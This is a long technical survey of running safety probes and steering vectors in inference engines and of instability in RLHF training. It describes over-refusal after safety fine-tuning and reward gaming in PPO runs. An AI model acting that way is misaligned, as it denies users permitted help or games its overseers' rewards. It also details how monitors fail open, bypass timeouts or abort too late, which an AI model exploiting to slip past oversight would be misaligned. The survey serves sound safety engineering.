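An inline probe can crash or hang, so Undercurrent lets engineers set a time limit and choose what happens when the probe exceeds it. The probe can either fail open, which lets the answer continue unchecked, or fail closed, which stops it. Khatri recommends failing open for probes that monitor quality, and failing closed where unchecked text would be worse than an interrupted answer.

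A probe that runs on every token must be extremely reliable if the system fails closed, because even rare timeouts can interrupt many answers. Suppose the probe exceeds its time limit on one token in 10,000, at random. About 5% of 500-token answers would then end early, roughly 100 times the flag rate of Anthropic's latest classifier system. At the same failure rate, a probe that ran only once per request, on the last token of the prompt, would interrupt 0.01% of answers.

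Undercurrent also has a circuit breaker that removes the probe's time limit after five failures in a row, to avoid waiting for a timeout on every token. Without a limit, the engine waits for as long as the probe takes, so the delay gets longer if the probe is merely slow. The probe also no longer fails closed when it is late, so engineers who rely on that behaviour should test what happens after the fifth failure.

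vLLM runs all the requests in a batch through the model together, so if the engine waits 250 milliseconds for one user's probe, everyone else in the batch waits too. Khatri therefore advises against this kind of timed wait when vLLM is serving several users at once. The alternatives are an asynchronous probe or an inline probe that is fast enough to need no time limit.

### Why an abort comes late

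A probe reads an activation during the same forward pass that produces the next token. Even if the probe detects a problem in the last token of the prompt, the engine is already computing the first token of the answer. In Khatri's demonstration with GPT-2 and the Hugging Face library, a toxicity probe detected an insult during prefill and stopped the request, but the model had already produced one token, a line break.

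The delay is longer in vLLM because the engine schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests. Khatri expects the engine to generate at least one more token after the one that triggered the abort, and a few under heavy load. If the engine runs in a separate process from the code that handles the probes' outputs, that code has to collect the activations after each step, which can delay the abort by up to another step.

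A few extra tokens seldom matter in a chat, but they can matter more for an agent, because its software may run a command as soon as the last token arrives. It is safer to hold each token back until the probe has scored it, as Alfano and colleagues did when they tested Iris.

### What serving a probe costs

The published measurements come from very different settings. Khatri tested Undercurrent on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, using the Hugging Face library on a laptop CPU. Every configuration that didn't deliberately slow the probe down ran within 7% of the speed without probes, and several were nominally faster. Khatri concludes only that the overhead was indistinguishable from noise, and gives no figure for GPUs. The test didn't involve vLLM, continuous batching or the slowdown from switching off CUDA graphs, so it can't be used to estimate how much Undercurrent would slow inference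 in production.

The Iris test was much closer to production. Alfano and colleagues ran Beam, the large model that Iris reads, in SGLang on four Nvidia B300 GPUs, with CUDA graphs enabled for decode. The workload was recorded agent sessions. The probe ran either on one of the four GPUs or on a separate fifth GPU. The table shows the results for 64 simultaneous users. Throughput per GPU for the five-GPU setup is calculated from the other figures (0.994 × 4/5).

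| | Loss of throughput | Loss of throughput per GPU | Median time to complete a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | – | – | 3.16 s |
| Probe on a shared GPU | 4.8% | 4.8% | 3.72 s |
| Probe on a fifth GPU | 0.6% | about 20% | 3.50 s |

The paper's abstract reports 0.6%, the most favourable of these figures. That is too small to distinguish from zero, because throughput without the probe drifted by up to 1.4% during the tests. The 4.8% figure is somewhat too high, because about 0.8 percentage points of it came from a slightly longer measuring period.

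Users would notice the delay more than the loss of throughput. With the probe on a shared GPU, the median time to the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and complete responses took 18% longer. Even with a fifth GPU, they took 11% longer. Part of this delay comes from holding tokens back until their scores arrive.

Sharing a GPU looks like the better choice for most services. Making up for a 4.8% loss on four GPUs takes about a fifth of a GPU, so adding a whole one makes sense only if the shorter delay justifies the expense. One dedicated GPU might be able to serve several copies of the model, since Iris needs only about 690,000 operations per token, but in this test each copy had its own.

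### Keeping up with the engine

All of this code depends on details of vLLM or SGLang that their developers can change without warning. Undercurrent reads undocumented parts of vLLM, so Khatri limits it to version 0.28 and has it check the version and the expected data structures when it starts. A team that needs a security fix from version 0.29 has to wait for a new release of Undercurrent or adapt the code on its own. Serving users over the web also takes extra work, because vLLM's standard server loads Undercurrent's extension but doesn't capture activations.

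Goodfire changed SGLang's source code directly. It chose SGLang over vLLM because it expected to need fewer changes, and it kept those changes small. It still had to handle inconsistencies in the engine, such as a field for sequence lengths that means one thing in prefill and another in decode. Modifying the source gives a team complete control, but the team has to merge its changes into every new version of the engine it wants to use.

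vLLM-Lens is a plugin, so its users don't need to maintain a modified engine. It also works with models spread across several machines. Its developers found it about 20% slower than plain vLLM when it captured one layer for every token of a 30-billion-parameter model. That is a good result for research, where the usual alternative is a much slower library, but four times the loss that Iris caused on a shared GPU. The comparison is rough because vLLM-Lens returned the activations themselves, while Iris returned only scores. vLLM-Lens is also built for experiments, so it isn't a substitute for the queues, time limits and aborts in Undercurrent.

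For a large model on several GPUs, the Iris integration has the strongest published evidence, and Reflection AI provides instructions for both SGLang and vLLM. Alfano and colleagues mention one other such integration, which Lubana and colleagues at Goodfire described in an October 2026 account of cybersecurity monitors for Kimi K3. Goodfire has not released it openly, so other teams would have to write their own code, with the description as a guide.

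## Steering activations while a model serves users

A probe leaves the model's computation unchanged. Steering alters it, so an error in the serving code can change what a user reads. At chosen layers, and for chosen tokens, the software replaces the activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *v* is the steering vector and α sets the strength. If *v* has length 1, adding α*v* raises the activation's component along *v* by α and leaves everything perpendicular to *v* unchanged. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

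### Choosing a vector and a strength

The simplest way to get *v* is to run the model on texts that show a behaviour, such as refusing, and on texts that don't, then subtract the second group's mean activation from the first's. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) did this with 144 examples per concept in *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods.

Vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild each activation *x* from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Its encoder gives each direction *d*_f a strength *z*_f, which is usually zero, and its decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to recognisable topics, and any of them can serve as *v*.

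Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead clamped a feature, which means fixing its strength at α. They also added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to rebuild, so the unchanged terms cancel and leave

*x*′ = *x* + (α − *z*_f) *d*_f

Clamping therefore steers by an amount that depends on how active the feature already is. If each feature has its own activation threshold, as in their autoencoders, the server needs only the clamped feature's weights, not the whole dictionary.

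A larger steering strength α increases the effect but makes the answer worse. In AxBench, models followed instructions less well as the strength rose, with every steering method. When steering was applied in earlier layers, the target concept eventually became weaker too. Developers usually try a fixed set of strengths and keep the one whose outputs score best, according to *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026).

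Finding which layers to steer, and how strongly, can take many trials. The financial technology company Ramp built a public steering demonstration on the model Qwen 2.5 7B and found that only a narrow range of middle layers and strengths worked. Steering early layers damaged grammar, steering late layers damaged fluency, and steering too strongly made the model switch to Mandarin. Ramp then moved to the larger Gemma 3 27B and tested 1,280 configurations, according to ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026).

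It is also risky to assume that changing α changes only the strength of a vector's effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Two other vectors each worked on their own, but their sum steered the model towards an unrelated task. Hewitt deliberately looked for such vectors, so ordinary ones may be more predictable, but a team that combines vectors still has to test the combinations. Four vectors, each either off or at one of three strengths, give 256 combinations.

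### Writing to a shared batch

Like a probe, steering requires keeping track of which request each row belongs to. It also needs a vector and a strength, α, for every row. One solution is to keep a table of vectors on the GPU, along with a list that assigns each row a vector from the table and an α. Unsteered rows get an α of zero.

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plugin that lets each request override the steering vector and its strength. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) uses a grid of bits, one for each pairing of a request with a steering or monitoring program, to mark which programs may act on which rows. Both tools make the steering operation part of the CUDA graph. OrigaMI's grid stays at a fixed memory address while its contents change at every step, so the engine doesn't have to record the graph again.

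If a model is split across eight GPUs and each adds the steering vector α*v* to its partial result before the engine sums them, the total includes 8α*v* instead of α*v*. If the vector is added after the sum, every GPU has to add it, or their copies of the activation will differ.

Fused operations cause less trouble for simple steering than for probes. Where vLLM splits the residual stream into two tensors, adding α*v* to either one gives the right sum, but adding it to both doubles the effect. Clamping is harder because the software needs the complete activation to calculate the steering strength. To steer values inside a fused operation, engineers have to split the operation, which slows the model. Blum and colleagues' prototype can't restore the fused version when steering is off.

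Steering can also interfere with probes. Adding a steering vector *v*, scaled by α, changes a linear probe's score by α(*w* · *v*) if the probe, with weights *w*, reads the activation just after the addition. A threshold chosen on unsteered traffic will then flag too much or too little. Reading the activation before the addition avoids this shift for a probe on the same layer, but a probe on a later layer needs recalibrating.

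### Steered text in the cache

Suppose two requests begin with the same 10,000 tokens of operator instructions, and the engine steers the first request from its first token at layer 20. In later layers, the keys and values it stores for those tokens come from steered activations. If the engine matches cache entries by tokens alone, it will reuse those keys and values for the second request, which nobody meant to steer. The second user then gets a partly steered answer, and the engine reports no error. If the unsteered request comes first, the steered request reuses unsteered keys and values, and the steering is weaker than intended.

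The engine can avoid this by including the vector, layers and strength in the cache's lookup key. Each setting then needs its own cached copy of the instructions, which would take 3.3 gigabytes in the 80-layer model described earlier, so ten strengths would need 33 gigabytes. OrigaMI doesn't yet support different steering for requests that share a cached prefix.

Steering takes less compute if it begins after the shared text. *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* gives another reason to limit which tokens are steered. Steering the whole sequence could harm general ability even at a carefully chosen strength, while vectors that acted only on prompt tokens avoided this. Steering only the last few tokens of the prompt would also let the server reuse its computation for the operator's instructions.

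The cache also makes steering harder to reverse. Setting α to zero halfway through a conversation stops new additions, but the model still attends to the steered keys and values cached from earlier turns. To remove the effect completely, the engine has to process the conversation again without steering.

### What the addition costs

For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, steering one layer takes 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions per token. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion operations per token, so steering one layer adds 0.00005% to the computation. Steering all 32 layers adds 0.0016%.

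Measured slowdowns are much larger, because most of the slowdown comes from fitting the operation into the engine. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested their vLLM-based tool on a 28-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter model, using one Nvidia A6000 GPU. They set the vectors to zero so that steering wouldn't change the length of the answers. The table shows how much throughput fell compared with vLLM alone. The batched tests used continuous batching, with no fixed batch size.

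| Steering | Batched, up to 128 tokens | Batched, up to 2,048 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10.3% | 4.2% | 13.6% |
| All 28 layers | 12.3% | 6.5% | 16.2% |
| Three vectors on all layers | 18.9% | 9.4% | 23.0% |

Steering 28 layers slowed the server little more than steering one, so most of the slowdown came from having the steering code in place at all. The slowdown may have been greater on a well-tuned server. Unsteered vLLM produced only 68 tokens a second for a single request, although this GPU can read the model's 3 gigabytes of weights, as it must for each token, about 250 times a second. The baseline probably ran without CUDA graphs, in which case the table leaves out the slowdown from switching them off.

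Blum and colleagues compared steering tools against vLLM running with CUDA graphs. They used Llama 3.1 8B on two A100 GPUs and sent 250 prompts without limiting the arrival rate. Steering one layer with OrigaMI increased the time between tokens by 1.2%. The research libraries NNsight and TransformerLens, which launch each operation from the CPU, increased it by 154% and 443%. EasySteer's general mode was similarly slow. EasySteer now has a mode that runs inside the graph and is about as fast as OrigaMI, but more complex steering still interrupts the graph and can cut throughput by up to 39%.

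OrigaMI reduced throughput by an average of 1.84% across nine steering and monitoring programs and four models, the largest with 123 billion parameters. Running a complete SAE adds more overhead. One SAE increased the time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, and five increased it by 13.5% to 42.8%. On a 70-billion-parameter model, five SAEs also used 11.5 gigabytes on each GPU. A team that needs only one feature's direction can avoid nearly all of this overhead.

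The figures for other tools are harder to use. The 20% slowdown reported for vLLM-Lens was for capturing activations, not steering. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) reports that the vLLM-based engine behind the public steering service of Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, has over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But Lin describes the engine's speed relative to ordinary serving only as "near-production".

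### Prompts and small fine-tunes

The obvious alternative to steering is an instruction in the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, a 100-token instruction adds about 13 megabytes to each conversation's cache. With 64 conversations of 4,000 tokens each, this increases the data that the GPUs fetch at every step by about 1.7%, close to the measured overhead of good steering software. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, also concludes that the difference in computing overhead is too small to justify steering, which needs extra files and integration work.

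Prompting gives better results than steering activations. AxBench tested methods on 500 concepts, for example by trying to make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

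| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a small trained change to activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA, a small fine-tune | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both detection and steering | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

These figures are averages over two layers in each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Prompting had a larger lead on the 9B model, which is discouraging for steering commercial models.

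Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because many features had poor labels. They relabelled features of Gemma 2 9B using tagged posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. The best groups of features then came close to AxBench's LoRA score, though prompting still did better. They kept only the 50 best-matching feature-label pairs for each test, so the result doesn't show that a team can find a good feature for the behaviour it needs. They consider feature steering less useful in production because it is, in their words, "controlled damage". Shone and Dunlap report that the fixed output vectors of individual neurons steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods. Using these vectors avoids training, but prompting still works better.

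AxBench mostly measures how well a method adds a topic, whereas a safeguard has to suppress something while a user tries to bring it back. Steering has an advantage here because a user can write text that overrides an instruction but can't edit a vector on the server. This is a better argument for using steering as a safeguard than speed or cost. Wu's essay describes vectors trained with a newer method, RePS, that withstood prompt-based attacks that defeated suppression prompts.

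Steering can also be conditional. One method that Blum and colleagues implemented compares the activation at layer 12 with a stored vector and adds a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23 only if the two are similar enough. The comparison is in effect a probe with a threshold, so it will have false positives, as other probes do.

Another argument for steering is that operators can change a running model's behaviour without retraining it. OrigaMI switches a program on or off in microseconds, while restarting the server took 28 to 60 seconds. But a team can edit a system prompt just as easily, and serving systems such as S-LoRA already select a different LoRA fine-tune for each request in a batch.

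If every request needs the same steering, it may not need special serving code, because adding a constant α*v* to every token is equivalent to adding a bias term to the layer. Some steering that varies with the activations can also be built into the weights. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an edit that GPT-6 Astra made to a small Qwen model's weights to improve its mathematics. The edit was equivalent to steering along one fixed direction, with a strength that depended linearly on the current activations. Developers can also steer a model during training to make it less prone to unwanted traits, as The Decoder reports of Anthropic's "persona vectors", and then serve it normally.

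### Side effects and documented use

A steering vector that works on average can fail on particular inputs. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vector's effect weakened or reversed on some prompts. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) adds that one fixed strength often gives poor results across varied inputs, and commercial traffic is highly varied.

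*Steering at the Source* (2026) found that steering a model in directions unlike its normal activations quickly made its text incoherent, and that general ability tests were poor at detecting this. Refusals also need separate tests. Promptfoo's *Steering Vector Safety Gap* summarises a study of three small open models in which vectors for apparently harmless traits, such as openness, weakened the models' safety training.

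The clearest evidence of commercial use comes from the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of safeguards for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines. The safeguards make Claude less effective through methods such as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". The passage has no information on how often Anthropic uses steering or how well it works. The safeguards' stated purpose is to enforce a ban on using Claude to develop competing models, not to prevent dangerous answers.

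Unlike the cybersecurity and biology filters, these safeguards don't switch to another model or notify the user. When they misclassify a request, the user gets a worse answer and has no reason to appeal, so complaints will reveal few of the mistakes. Anthropic would have to find them by reviewing a sample of affected requests.

No company appears to have published results from using steering vectors to prevent harmful answers on live traffic. Ramp and Neuronpedia offer steering to the public, but for exploring how models work.

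## Training methods that become unstable at scale

Preference training and reinforcement learning, unlike steering, change the model's weights, and their training runs are fragile. An algorithm that works on a small model can fail on a larger one, or it can work for several days and then fail in the same run.

### The two main objectives

Reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty on the change in the response's probability, from π₀ under the starting model to π under the current one:

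*r* − β log(π / π₀)

The average of the logarithm over the model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, set β to 0.05. At that value, a response that has become 22,000 times as likely as it was at the start loses only half a point of reward.

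The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), calculates each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the reward predicted by a second network. PPO makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more likely and those of worse-than-expected responses less likely. It removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, before sampling new responses. GRPO, a simpler variant, doesn't need the second network because it uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as the expected reward.

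Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither the reward model nor the sampling. For a preferred response *y*_c and a rejected one *y*_r, it minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(*y*_c) / π₀(*y*_c)) − log(π(*y*_r) / π₀(*y*_r))])

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). To express 73% confidence in the preferred response, the expression inside σ has to reach 1. With β at 0.05, the bracket then has to reach 20, so the preferred response must gain on the rejected one by a factor of 485 million. Spread over two 30-token summaries, that is a factor of about 1.4 per token. With β at 0.5, a total factor of 7.4 would be enough. A low β therefore lets the model move far from its starting point under either objective.

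DPO's loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both become less likely. Huang and colleagues saw this in their runs. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, which have no preference judgments. At all three model sizes they tried, DPO's implied scores also ranked validation pairs less accurately than an ordinary reward model did.

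### How a run fails

Collapse is the easiest failure to notice because the reward drops sharply, but reward gaming is harder to spot because the reward keeps rising. In two of the runs by Huang and colleagues with a 1-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85. At a β of 0.05, the penalties were about 2.5 and 4.25 points, and the reward model's score rose by more than that, so the training objective still improved. But the resulting summaries ran words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred them to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 7-billion-parameter model.

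Length growth is a milder form of the same problem. The judge favored longer PPO summaries, and PPO produced longer summaries than the model did before reinforcement learning. PPO still won when the team compared summaries of equal length, so the gain was real but smaller than in the raw figures. In longer tasks, answers also grow until they reach the length limit, and the software cuts them off before they earn a reward.

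| Setting | Risk if too low | Risk if too high |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Slow progress | Collapse |
| β | Reward gaming | Little change from the starting model |
| Upper limit on probability changes | Lower final performance | Lower final performance, instability |
| Response length limit | Cut-off answers, instability | Slow early progress |
| Batch size | Early stagnation on new tasks | Slow early progress |
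| Share of safety examples | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests |

### Details outside the algorithm

Two programs can run the same algorithm with the same settings and get different results. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with PPO and its predecessor, TRPO, in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. The standard PPO code contained nine additions that the PPO paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during training. The researchers removed these from PPO and added similar ones to TRPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each result on three simulated walking and hopping tasks.

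| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

TRPO with the additions beat PPO without them on every task, and on Humanoid it also beat the full version of PPO by 28%. Most of PPO's apparent advantage over TRPO came from the additions.

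Those agents had tiny networks, with two layers of 64 units, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about language models. Huang and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in language models when they reproduced a 2020 OpenAI experiment on summarising forum posts. They listed 25 details that a team needs to get right. For example, many programs pad short training examples to a common length with the token that marks the end of a text, then ignore that token during training, so the model never learns to stop. Another detail is dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. If it stays on, the same token gets a different probability each time, and PPO registers a change in the model before any update has taken place.

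According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the original implementations adjusted the penalty coefficient β during training to keep the divergence near a target, while most current ones hold β fixed.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Large reinforcement learning runs generate responses with an inference engine such as vLLM, then use separate training software to recompute the responses' probabilities and update the weights. Both programs load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the order matter. In BF16, the 16-bit number format common in training, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice therefore rounds back to 1 each time, while adding the two 0.003s together first and then adding 1 gives about 1.0078.

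These errors build up over dozens of layers. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens that vLLM gave a probability of 1 and the training software gave a probability of 0. Most differences are far smaller. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured an average of 0.0008 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token for unmodified vLLM in BF16. At that rate, the gap over a 10,000-token answer would average 8 nats, so the training software would typically give the whole answer a probability about 3,000 times lower than vLLM did.

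PPO and GRPO assume that the model in training wrote the responses. With a mismatch, a slightly different model wrote them, and training becomes "off-policy" without any error message. The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution by the importance ratio

*k* = *p* / *q*

where *p* is the trainer's probability for the token and *q* is the engine's.

Suppose the engine gives a token a probability of 1% and the trainer gives it 2%. In 10,000 draws, the engine produces the token about 100 times, but the trainer would have produced it about 200 times, so each occurrence should count double (*k* = 2). Now suppose the engine gives another token a probability of 0.01% and the trainer gives it 20%. The token appears about once in 10,000 draws, but that one occurrence counts 2,000 times and can dominate the whole update. The exact correction is therefore right on average but can be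 extremely noisy.

Yao and colleagues therefore capped the ratio, a method known as truncated importance sampling. With a cap of 3, the second token counts 3 times instead of 2,000. This makes the update much less noisy but also biased. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, the conference version of their work, reports that the cap stabilised training even when the engine used heavily rounded weights. Training libraries such as verl now offer the correction as a documented option.

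The engine also has to report the right *q*. Many engines discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. If the remaining tokens have a total probability of 90%, *q* for a token with an original probability of 45% should be 50%, because the engine now draws it half the time. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as a separate source of mismatch, which more precise arithmetic can't fix. Yao and colleagues had to patch vLLM to get the adjusted figure.

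### How much damage the mismatch does

Rounding is hard to identify as the cause of a training collapse because many other things could have caused it. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of rounding with VeXact, a sampling engine whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. Two runs trained the same 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics, one with vLLM and one with VeXact. The vLLM run improved until step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on a mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a competition score of 0.534.

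In a second experiment, which trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, the problem did not show up in a common warning signal, the estimated KL divergence between successive models. In one version, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, but the KL estimates were similar to those of the healthy run. These estimates compared the trainer's new probabilities with its old ones, so they did not include the engine's probabilities.

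The gap between the engine and the trainer is a better signal. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that this gap grew before every collapse they observed. They tested algorithms on 1,460 mathematics questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already answer between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should therefore approach 100% on them. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two training libraries, verl and Oat.

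| Method | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO in BF16 | 73%, 84% | Collapsed |
| With a capped ratio for each token | 82%, 88% | Collapsed |
| With one ratio for the whole response | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 instead of BF16 | 99% | Stable |

The choice of library made slightly more difference (11 and 6 percentage points) than adding the capped ratio did (9 and 4 points). A paper that tested each algorithm in a different library could easily have ranked them wrongly.

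FP16 also uses 16 bits per number, but it has eight times the precision of BF16 near 1. With FP16, both orders of addition in the rounding example give the same result. Switching to it takes only a few lines of code. It also avoids the extra pass through the model that the usual corrections need, which Qi and colleagues estimate takes about 25% of the training computation. Running the engine at 32-bit precision also prevented collapse, but generation took almost three times as long.

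The drawback of FP16 is its narrower range. Its largest number is about 66,000, compared with about 3 × 10³⁸ for BF16, so values in a very large model could overflow. Qi and colleagues consider this solvable, but their largest dense model had 14 billion parameters and their mixture-of-experts model had 30 billion, so developers of much larger models can't assume that switching to FP16 will work.

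### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models are mixtures of experts. At each layer, a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the router picks, turning a tiny difference into a large one. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that these differences in routing were a major cause of the most extreme mismatches. In one trained model, the exact correction was so noisy that the theoretical limit on its error was more than 20 times the limit without any correction of this kind.

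A single cap on the ratio also treats tokens unequally. Suppose the trainer's odds for each of two tokens are three times the engine's. If the trainer gives the first token a probability of 10% and the second 99%, the ratio *k* is 2.8 for the first and only 1.02 for the second. A cap of 2 limits only the first token, although the disagreement in odds is the same size. Yu and colleagues instead set the cap at 1 + λ(1 − *p*), where *p* is the trainer's probability for the token, so the cap tightens as *p* rises. With λ at 1, the caps are 1.9 and 1.01, and both tokens exceed them.

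Their method had the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for each of three mixture-of-experts models. With the formula alone, the cap for tokens whose probability *p* was very close to 1 became tighter than the rounding error in the stored probabilities, so it was limiting noise. The team fixed this with a line of code that sets a minimum of 0.005 for 1 − *p*. Without that line, average accuracy fell from 34.78% to 29.02%. Anyone who implemented the formula from a summary of the method would probably leave it out.

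Other teams try to prevent the mismatch between the engine and the trainer. One approach records which experts the engine used and makes the trainer use the same ones. Another, used by VeXact, relies on operations that give the same result whatever else is in the batch, but this makes it somewhat slower.

### What small runs can predict

Researchers usually compare algorithms in short runs, because long ones are expensive. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out when such comparisons hold. They trained models on mathematics problems and fitted the pass rate *R* after *C* GPU-hours to the curve

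*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

The run starts at *R*₀ and approaches a ceiling, *A*. It makes half of its total gain by *C*_mid, and *B* sets how steep the climb is.

The type of loss, the numerical precision, the batch size and the length limit could all change the ceiling. Computing the model's final layer at 32-bit precision, which reduces the mismatch, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Rescaling the advantages, averaging the loss differently or penalising long answers mainly changed the speed.

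A choice that raises the performance ceiling can look worse early in training. With 768 responses per batch, the fitted curve has a ceiling of 0.610 and reaches half its total gain at 2,542 GPU-hours, compared with 0.645 and 10,909 GPU-hours for a batch of 2,048. After 4,000 GPU-hours, the smaller batch has made 70% of its total gain and the larger one only 15%. If both started from a pass rate of 0.2, the larger batch would take the lead only at about 45,000 GPU-hours. A researcher with a budget of 4,000 GPU-hours would therefore recommend the smaller batch, even though the larger one eventually performs better.

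The effect of each change also depends on the rest of the training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices and then reversed them one at a time, the performance ceiling hardly moved. The 32-bit final layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in this combined recipe, though it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. When a paper reports a large gain from one change, the gain may come from compensating for a weakness elsewhere in the setup.

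The team fitted curves to the first half of a run with their final recipe, and these predicted the second half well, including in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Such predictions work only if the run stays stable. Their initial baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours and a standard GRPO recipe after about 6,000, so a 2,000-hour test would have missed both breakdowns. Both were linked to answers that hit the length limit. Runs with 768 responses per batch typically became unstable once 10% to 15% of answers hit that limit. GSPO, an algorithm that uses one importance-sampling ratio for the whole response, was competitive on the smaller model but sometimes diverged. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the diverged runs on that model but not those on the larger mixture-of-experts model.

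All of these experiments used tasks with answers that a program can check. Safety training often relies instead on a reward model, which the policy can learn to exploit, so its training curves may be less predictable.

### Side effects of safety training

Safety fine-tuning is also sensitive to the share of safety examples in the training data. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied this share while fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They counted false refusals on XSTest, which includes harmless questions with dangerous-sounding words, such as how to "smash" an exam.

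| Share of safety examples | False refusals |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 40% | 84% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 70% | 81% |
| 100% | 97% |

The absolute figures are doubtful, because it would be odd for a model trained without safety examples to refuse 63% of harmless questions, and the paper describes the measure as a "precision", which is not the same as the share of questions refused. The trend is more believable. About half of the increase between 0% and 40% came from the first tenth of safety data. The dip at 70% suggests that results can vary by several points for no clear reason, so a team that tried only two or three mixtures could easily pick a poor one.

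Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to repetitive refusals, which lead the model to learn a few stock phrases very well and apply them too widely. In one safety dataset, only 4.8% of the two-word sequences in the answers were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general data. More varied refusals should therefore help, though this experiment didn't test them.

Their solution adds a penalty to the training loss when the activations in the middle layers vary mostly along a few directions, a pattern that accompanied the false refusals. The penalty reduced false refusals by about 35 percentage points, while the model still rejected 98% of unsafe prompts and did at least as well on general benchmarks. However, the evidence comes from a small model, and anyone who uses the method has to choose the strength of the penalty and the layers it covers. Each candidate setting needs its own refusal tests,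 because the reward curve of a training run would not show these side effects.

### What a sweep costs

The obvious way to find good settings is to try many combinations. Testing every combination of four settings with three values each takes 3⁴ = 81 runs. Khatri and colleagues used up to 4,000 GPU-hours for a short comparison, 16,000 for a longer one and 100,000 for their largest run. The last column is based on an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour.

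| Length of each run | GPU-hours for 81 runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 GPU-hours | 324,000 | $1.0 million |
| 16,000 GPU-hours | 1,296,000 | $3.9 million |
| 100,000 GPU-hours | 8,100,000 | $24.3 million |

Adding the share of safety examples as a fifth setting would triple these figures, as would running each combination with three seeds. Repeats are hard to avoid when the differences are small. Identical runs of the final recipe varied enough that Khatri and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.02 in the ceiling as noise.

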